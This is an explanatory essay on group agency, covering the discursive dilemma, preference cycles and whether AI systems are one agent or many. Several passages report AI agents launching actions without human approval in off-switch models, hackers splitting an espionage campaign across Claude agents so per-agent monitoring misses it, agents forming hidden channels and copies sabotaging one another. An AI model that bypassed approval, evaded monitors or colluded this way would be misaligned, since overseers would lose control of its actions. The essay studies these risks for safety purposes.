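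A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements. Giving up universal domain would work if the members' views were suitably aligned. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all at one end. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. The three judges cannot line up this way. Cat would have to stand at one end, because she alone finds the defendant liable, and both Ana and Ben would have to stand next to her. Discussion may align people's views in this way, but it is not guaranteed to.

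If a group gave up anonymity, one person could decide for everyone, or at least settle contradictions, as company directors often do. If the court gave up systematicity, it could vote on only the contract and the breach, and then deduce whether the defendant is liable. If it gave up completeness, it could accept only what all three judges accept. It would then never contradict itself, but in this case it would have no opinion on any of the three questions.

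List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, argue that groups that solve this problem can be agents over and above their members. Such a group cannot simply take a majority vote on each claim. If the employees reason from their views on the three points, for example, the group will decide to buy the device although every member is against it. This decision still comes entirely from the members' judgements and the group's procedure.

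### Whether talk of group minds is shorthand

A sceptic could reply that "the firm wants higher profits" is just a short way of saying that its managers or shareholders do. In this view, there are only individuals and the rules they follow.

In reply, List argues that social scientists need group agents in their explanations. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two states. He says that if the best explanation of a group's behaviour treats the group as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because physicists need it to explain how things move.

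The discursive dilemma rules out the simplest version of the sceptic's view, in which "the court believes this" means "most of the judges believe this". A more careful version survives, in which anyone who knew what each judge thought and how the court combined their votes could predict every ruling without mentioning the court's beliefs. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related objection, that List and Pettit's central argument is invalid. Even if a group believes things that few of its members believe, it does not follow that we cannot predict the group's beliefs from facts about its members.

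Outsiders rarely know a large organisation in detail, so treating it as one agent may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. That is a weaker reason to believe in group agents than List and Pettit wanted. However, someone who knew everything about a person's brain cells might be able to predict that person's actions without mentioning beliefs, and few people conclude from this that nobody has beliefs.

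*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2023) argues that treating a group as an agent can hide the real explanation of what it does, because members can vote strategically. Suppose three judges vote only on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it, and the court finds the defendant liable if a majority says yes to both. Ana believes there was a valid contract but no breach, so she thinks the defendant is not liable. If honest votes would lead to a finding of liability, she can prevent it by voting that there was no valid contract. The court then officially finds that there was no valid contract, although two of the three judges, including Ana, believe there was. To explain that finding, we need to know what Ana wanted. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen adds that misreported votes can give a group false beliefs, in which case treating it as an agent does not help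 us predict its behaviour.

False beliefs do not stop something from being an agent, since people have them too. Moen's argument is a stronger objection to List's claim that we need group agents to explain what groups do. The objection is most convincing for small committees whose members can see how each vote will affect the result. In a large firm, an employee who files a routine report may not know which decision it will influence, and so has less opportunity to act strategically.

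### What a group wants

Majority voting can also give a group inconsistent goals. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, discovered this in the eighteenth century. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat are planning a trip. Ana's order of preference is beach, mountains, city. Ben's is mountains, city, beach, and Cat's is city, beach, mountains. A majority then prefers the beach to the mountains and the mountains to the city, but a majority also prefers the city to the beach.

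| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ana | Beach | Lake | Mountains |
| Ben | Lake | Mountains | Beach |
| Cat | Mountains | Beach | Lake |

Ana and Cat prefer the beach to the lake, Ana and Ben prefer the lake to the mountains, and Ben and Cat prefer the mountains to the beach. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person has a clear ranking.

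Preferences like these can cost a group money. If the three have booked the mountains and each change of booking costs £10, a majority will vote to switch to the lake, then to the beach, and then back to the mountains. They end up with the trip they started with and £30 less. Economists call this a money pump. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a more general theorem about combining rankings, and List and Pettit (2004) compare their own result with it.

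A group can protect itself from money pumps by giving every member a veto. Suppose Ana and Ben share a pizza and swap it for another only if neither objects. The numbers, from an example by Wentworth and Lorell, show how much Ana and Ben each value three toppings.

| | Ana | Ben |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

If Ana and Ben have a mushroom pizza, they will swap it for pepperoni, which both prefer. But Ana will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Ben will veto the reverse. The pair's preferences are incomplete because it prefers neither mushroom nor anchovy to the other and keeps whichever it has. This differs from valuing the two equally. The pair also refuses to swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, so if refusing to swap meant valuing two pizzas equally, mushroom and pepperoni would both be equal to anchovy and therefore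 to each other, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Nobody can use these preferences as a money pump, because neither person accepts a swap that leaves them worse off. No series of swaps can therefore return them to the same pizza with less money. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. He suggested that such committees are often a better model of people and markets than a single agent with one consistent ranking.

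Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell pointed out that a committee with vetoes can miss improvements that all its members would welcome. Suppose that half the time Ana and Ben start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Each time, one of them vetoes the swap. They could instead agree beforehand that Ana will give up her veto in the first case and Ben will give up his in the second.

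| | Equally likely results | Ana's average | Ben's average |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Each gives up one veto | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

They still get anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both are better off. If one offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide when each veto applies, to keep the chance of getting anchovy the same. The deal also gives them a complete ranking: pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members of such a group have an incentive to turn it into a single agent with one set of preferences. Their argument, which they present as informal, requires that members can make binding deals and expect similar offers.

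Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this kind of loss by planning ahead. It rules out any plan that is worse than another by its own standards, then chooses freely among the rest. Ana and Ben would rule out refusing every swap, because accepting every swap is better for both. They could also accept only the pepperoni, which is better for Ana but worse for Ben than accepting every swap, and they need not prefer either of these two plans. A group can therefore avoid waste without becoming a single agent that ranks every option.

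This dispute also matters for AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist shutdown, but the proposal could fail if such systems tend to complete their preferences.

### Safe members in an unsafe group

A group may lack a property that all its members have. The court was inconsistent even though every judge was consistent, and the group planning the trip had no clear ranking even though each person in it did. Similarly, a group of AI agents can lack a property that makes each agent safe.

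A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In a standard model, an agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch it off. Suppose the agent thinks the action is equally likely to gain 6 or lose 4. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 3 on average if the person approves the action when it is good and switches the agent off when it is bad. An agent that is unsure whether an action is good therefore has a reason to wait, but the reason is weaker if the person makes mistakes.

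Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) that agents that would each wait for approval when acting alone may not wait when acting as a group. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertisement and can launch it without their manager's approval. Both agents want what is best for the firm, but each expects its own advertisement to make a small profit and the other's to make a loss. If both advertisements run, they share one budget. The manager knows how profitable each would be but sometimes makes mistakes.

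When the other advertisement is certain not to run, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). The table shows what the agents expect when both advertisements are possible, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, the manager might run only Agent 2's advertisement, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching its own, which raises its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 rather than 0.03). The only stable outcome is that both launch without approval, although both expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

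Even alone, the agents in this example would be close to the point where they stop waiting, and Agent 1 gains only 0.02 by launching first. But Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining the results of two actions. Corrigibility reliably carries over to the group when the results simply add up, because one agent's action then doesn't change the value of the other's and so gives the other agent no reason to stop waiting.

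The failure also depends on the agents being able to act without approval, so a manager who could lock both launches would prevent it. The model assumes the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. If they could explain why they expected a profit or a loss, they might agree on which advertisement was better.

Expecting another AI system to act without human approval can be enough reason for a system to do the same. An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait (6 rather than 4), but act if it expects the other to act (3 rather than 2).

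Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups. A group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone, and monitoring each agent separately can miss what the group is doing, as happened when hackers divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents. Some properties do carry over. For example, a group has no way to reach the internet if none of its agents has one.

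### Organisations and AI as new kinds of agent

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Organisations and AI systems both take in information from several sources and have to keep their beliefs consistent to work well. A team of AI agents would be both a group agent and an AI system, if the team counts as a single agent.

An organisation consists of people, and its beliefs depend on what they think, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or nothing from the people who design and operate it. List therefore does not need an impossibility theorem to argue that an AI system is a separate agent from the people who built it. He compares the builders to parents, who greatly influence their children but are not usually responsible for what those children do as adults.

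The comparison between companies and AI systems matters most when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and argues that holding the company itself responsible could have filled it. He expects similar gaps when an autonomous AI system causes harm even though its makers, owners and operators have all been reasonably careful.

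List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can reason and act morally or someone has agreed to accept liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too strict, because it would be hard to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible.

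## Whether AI systems are better modelled as one agent or as many

A company that runs a hundred copies of an AI model could be running one agent in a hundred places or a hundred similar agents. The unitary model treats an AI system as one agent with one set of goals, while the plural model treats it as many interacting agents. ("Model" in these terms means a way of describing a system, not a language model.) The choice affects what people expect the system to do, how they test it and whom they hold responsible for it.

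Much of the debate concerns future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Early discussions mostly assumed that either would arrive as a single system.

### The plural argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could become able to do every task without any single system that does them all. In a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he reasoned that AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, which developers can automate one by one, and that each advance speeds up further development. The result would be a growing collection of services, including the service of building new services, that could eventually do anything a general agent could.

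A service can be very capable and still have a narrow goal. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text, so it has no reason to acquire money or resist shutdown. Drexler later described intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

Drexler offers this partly as a recommendation, and developers have followed it only in part. They connect agents that each have one job, but those agents often run the same general model, which could do the other jobs too.

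In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion, partly from economics. Their patchwork hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They argue that no single model has all the necessary skills, and that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will often buy cheaper specialist models. Standard protocols let these agents find one another and exchange work. A network could then handle almost any task by passing it to suitable members. This ability might appear suddenly, when somebody adds a better orchestrator, and people might not notice it at first.

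In their example, an orchestrator produces a financial report with three agents. One searches for documents, one extracts the figures and one runs code to find trends. None of them could write the report alone, largely because they have different tools, but an operator could give all the tools to one agent.

The premise about missing skills has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models struggled with software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument from cost still holds, because a model that can do everything may be needlessly expensive for simple tasks such as sorting email.

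Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the accounting system's role in the economy. Language models learn from the record of this social intelligence, and agents can now copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to resemble the growth of a city.

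History may be a poor guide here. People achieved more mainly by organising, because they could not enlarge a scribe's brain or copy one scribe's memories into another. AI developers can train a larger model or give one instance everything that another has read.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme raises a different objection. He points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, which may by now cancel out their collective intelligence. He cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that adding more people eventually stops helping. If humanity has reached such a limit, AI agents that learned from humanity may be stuck at it too. Holme does not claim to know that this is so, and he would prefer that everyone stopped arguing from analogies with human society, which he admits he is doing himself.

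Some evidence from AI agents fits Holme's worry. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites studies in which groups of agents developed shared biases, or settled on scientific ideas too early when they communicated heavily. But his objection counts only against the forecast that groups of agents will be brilliant, not against describing them as groups. Information cascades and the loss of privately held facts are failures of interaction, so anyone who expects groups of agents to perform badly has a good reason to model them as many agents.

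### Several voices in one model

Evans and colleagues also find a community inside a single AI model. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them worked on.

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in each chain of thought, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. After allowing for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. In one chain of thought about rewriting a sentence, Gemini identified seven perspectives. The model proposed new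 wordings from one perspective and objected from another when these changed the meaning.

To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues used a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern while the model worked, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Randomly chosen patterns linked to conversation also helped, by about four percentage points more than unrelated patterns did.

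They also trained small models on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded the models for right answers. After 40 steps of reward training, one model solved about 38% of problems if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. For another model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

A conversational style can therefore improve reasoning, but text with several voices does not necessarily come from several agents. One novelist can write an argument among five characters, and a person working alone can ask and answer their own questions. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work much more often, which could explain a good part of the improvement without a society of agents.

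Gemini's accuracy in counting voices is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates, but each debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not show how often Gemini splits one person's deliberation into several perspectives. A chain of thought also does not reliably reveal how a model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how a model can give the right answer after writing invalid steps.

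Kim and colleagues decline to say whether these texts are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues make the bolder claim that the conversational structure causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. However, the causal experiments used small models and mostly simple arithmetic, and the evidence for the large models is correlational.

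### The unitary argument

The argument for modelling AI systems as one agent begins with the similarity between instances of a model, which share weights and tend to make the same choices. A human organisation has to recruit people with different interests and persuade them to work together, whereas an operator can give a thousand instances the same goal at once. Tomašev and colleagues, who favour modelling AI systems as many agents, concede that using copies of one model may reduce conflicts between goals within a group. They add that one coordinator can deal with every agent directly, without layers of management.

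OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, which has made the argument for modelling many agents as one more prominent. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of agents to a colony of bees. He says that because the bees all work for the hive, they "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

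The psychologist Michael Morris (2026) interprets the same incident differently in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, comparing the agents to a tribe held together by shared norms and institutions. The agents invented commands such as HOLD and VETO and persuaded one another to make sacrifices. They also introduced identity badges after impostors began to post messages, which suggests a group, since parts of a single mind would hardly need badges. Shared training may still explain why agents that had never dealt with one another cooperated so readily.

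A system can also have many parts but make decisions as one. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Such a system is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. Adding intellects or organising them better improves the system.

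Bostrom also describes a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be one AI or a world government with millions of staff. A collective superintelligence would be a singleton if it controlled the world and its members reliably carried out one set of decisions. If a million AI programs all work towards the same end, the risk of humans losing control to them may be much the same as with a single program.

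The last argument for the unitary model is that groups have an incentive to become coherent. A group with inconsistent goals wastes resources, like the three travellers who kept paying to change their booking. Competition may therefore favour systems that act on one consistent set of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between uncertain outcomes meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it maximises the average value of a single score, called utility.

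Drexler replies that this theorem has little bearing on groups. A system that never acts, or acts only once, meets the conditions trivially. Even if every member of a group maximises its own utility, there is no standard way to combine these utilities into one. Suppose Ana's agent scores plan A 10 points above plan B, and Ben's agent scores B 6 points above A. If we add the scores, A wins by 4. But utilities have no common unit, so we could just as well double all of Ben's agent's scores. His agent would make the same choices as before, but B would now win by 2. Drexler also points out that people can use a group in ways they cannot use a single agent. For example, a client who distrusts one agent's advice can ask its competitor.

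These replies show that a group can avoid becoming a single agent, not that it will. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into one agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally. His point about combining utilities also loses its force when every member is a copy with the same goal, since their utilities are then identical.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

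Researchers can also look for signs of integration in how a group behaves. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, does this with information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, for example, provides one bit. The information that two agents' current states give about a later result has four parts:

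total = from the first agent only + from the second agent only + from either agent + only from both together

Information is redundant if it is available from either agent alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. (This use of "synergy" differs from the one that means a group outperforming its best member.) Each row of the table shows a different way for coin tosses to determine the result.

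| What determines the result | Bits from agent 1 alone | Bits from agent 2 alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A coin that only agent 1 has seen | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| A coin that both have seen | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Whether each agent's own coin matches the other's | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

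Agents that all behave alike can easily get stuck in this game. If the target is 63 and all ten agents guess 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If they all move up to 7, the total is 70, which is too high, and the group may go back and forth forever. The group could succeed if seven agents guessed 6 and three guessed 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups with basic instructions, 200 in which each agent also had an invented personality, and 200 whose agents had personalities and instructions to think about what the others might do. One of his measures compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

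score = bits from the group's error − total of the bits from each agent's guess

A positive score means that the whole contains information about its future that the parts do not contain separately. The typical score, corrected for statistical bias, was positive under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups.

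Agents that had to think about the others settled into more distinct roles, and their groups behaved more predictably, but these groups did not solve the puzzle significantly more often. Across all the groups, success was more likely when redundancy and synergy were both high, and neither helped alone. Riedl concludes that agents need both a common aim and complementary contributions.

A positive score on this test indicates that the members do different things that fit together, which is closer to what people mean by a good team than by a single agent. Even a high score does not mean that the group is a single agent. Ten copies that always move in step are about as unified as a group can be, but they would score very badly. If each copy's guess fully predicted whether the next total would be too high or too low, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

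Riedl tested only one game and did not compare the groups with a single agent, which could find the number by halving the range after each guess. He also warns that very simple systems can have synergy, so it does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for using such tests before crediting a team's success to anything beyond the sum of its parts. This is sensible because many reported gains come from extra computing power.

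### Four hard cases

A more practical way to compare the unitary and plural models is to ask which one better predicts what a system will do.

Suppose Ana has ten identical copies of an AI model look for errors in ten files, and the copies cannot communicate. If we model the copies as one agent, we rightly predict that many of them will start in the same place. If each copy opens one file, with a 60% chance of choosing the main file and otherwise picking one of the other nine at random, the copies will open only 4.3 different files on average. Ten people who each chose a file at random would open 6.5, and one agent working down a list would open all ten.

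The copies act alike but do not coordinate, because none of them has any record of what the others chose. Their shared weights are enough to predict each copy's choice, but predicting the duplicated work requires modelling them as many agents. If Ana gives them a common list on which each copy marks the file it is taking, they will behave much more like a single agent.

When identical copies of an AI system have opposed instructions, it is better to model them as many agents. Anthropic's three copies with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another despite having the same weights. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a criterion that explains why. An agent has an individual objective if it can pursue that objective even when doing so conflicts with other agents' objectives or with the system's. Traders who each want to maximise their own profit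 meet this criterion, even though their objectives have the same content. The shared weights still matter, because Anthropic found that how the conflicts ended depended heavily on which AI model the copies ran.

Different AI models under one orchestrator can be more unified than identical copies in conflict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three have different jobs but serve only the common goal, so only the whole system acts independently. Modelling it as one agent therefore helps predict what it will try to do, but modelling it as many is better for predicting how it will fail, for example because a summary leaves out an essential fact or the team overrules its expert.

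This would change if the planner, executor and reviewer belonged to different firms that charged per task. The reviewer's owner would then profit from unnecessary reviews, and a reviewer that served its owner might recommend them at the system's expense.

When an AI model reasons alone, modelling it as one agent predicts its behaviour better than modelling it as many. The voices in its chain of thought share one context and cannot act independently, so failures caused by private information or conflicting actions cannot arise. Describing the model as many agents is still useful to developers, since training on dialogues seems to help. If the model starts subagents with separate contexts, it becomes an orchestrator, and information can be lost between contexts.

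In all four cases, modelling the system as many agents becomes more useful when the agents have separate goals or information. The number of different AI models in the system is a much poorer predictor of when this approach is useful.

### Choosing the unit to fit the question

A third view is that the choice between modelling an AI system as one agent or as many depends on the question being asked. Similarly, a tax office can correctly treat a firm as one taxpayer while a trade union correctly treats it as hundreds of employees.

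| Question about a team of AI agents | Most useful unit |
| :- | :- |
| Which mistakes will its members share? | The underlying AI model |
| Does an agent have the fact it needs? | The instance and its context |
| What will the team try to achieve? | The whole team, if it has a common goal |
| Who should pay for the harm it causes? | Usually the person or firm that runs it |

The third view is open to abuse if people decide whether a system is one agent or many only after seeing what it did. A company could advertise its product as a single coordinated system, then describe it as thousands of independent agents when one of them causes harm. A fair comparison would make that choice beforehand and test how well the resulting model predicts what happens.

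The choice of unit also affects safety testing. If all the instances amount to one agent, testers can examine a single instance thoroughly and expect the results to hold for the rest. Every copy then shares any flaw they miss and any repair to the weights. If the system is many agents, testers also need to run them together, with the instructions, tools and connections they will have in real use.

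Tomašev and colleagues would also monitor networks of agents after release. They suggest looking for tasks that a network can do but no member can do alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They would track trends as well as thresholds, because such abilities may build up gradually. They would keep some measures secret so that agents can't stay just below a known threshold.

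They argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages between agents are easier to inspect and regulate than a model's internal workings. This advantage shrinks if agents find hidden channels, as the OpenAI agents did.

Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents, with fixed roles like those in a court, which works no matter who the judge and lawyers are. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring AI for bias. They doubt that training by human feedback, which they compare to a parent correcting a child, can work for billions of agents. Drexler also expects competing services to check one another. He argues that collusion is easy to prevent because a service that always responds in the same way cannot negotiate. But LLM agents can negotiate, and an auditor with the same training as the system it audits may overlook the same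 mistakes.

Responsibility is easiest to assign under the unitary model, because there is usually one operator to answer for the system. With many agents, each may contribute a little to a harmful result that none of them decided on. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified legal owner and keeping tamper-proof records, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source. Agents that take on risky tasks would have to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently.

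When no single agent caused a harm, Tomašev and colleagues follow List in drawing on company law, under which a firm itself can be held liable. They would therefore sometimes treat a group of agents as one when assigning blame, even if AGI first emerged from many agents.

How much freedom the agents have also matters. Lee and colleagues point out that trading programs that rigidly carry out their firms' strategies form a society of firms rather than programs, and it is natural to hold those firms responsible. The hardest case would be a patchwork AGI that formed among agents with thousands of different owners, because no single firm would have built or run all of it.
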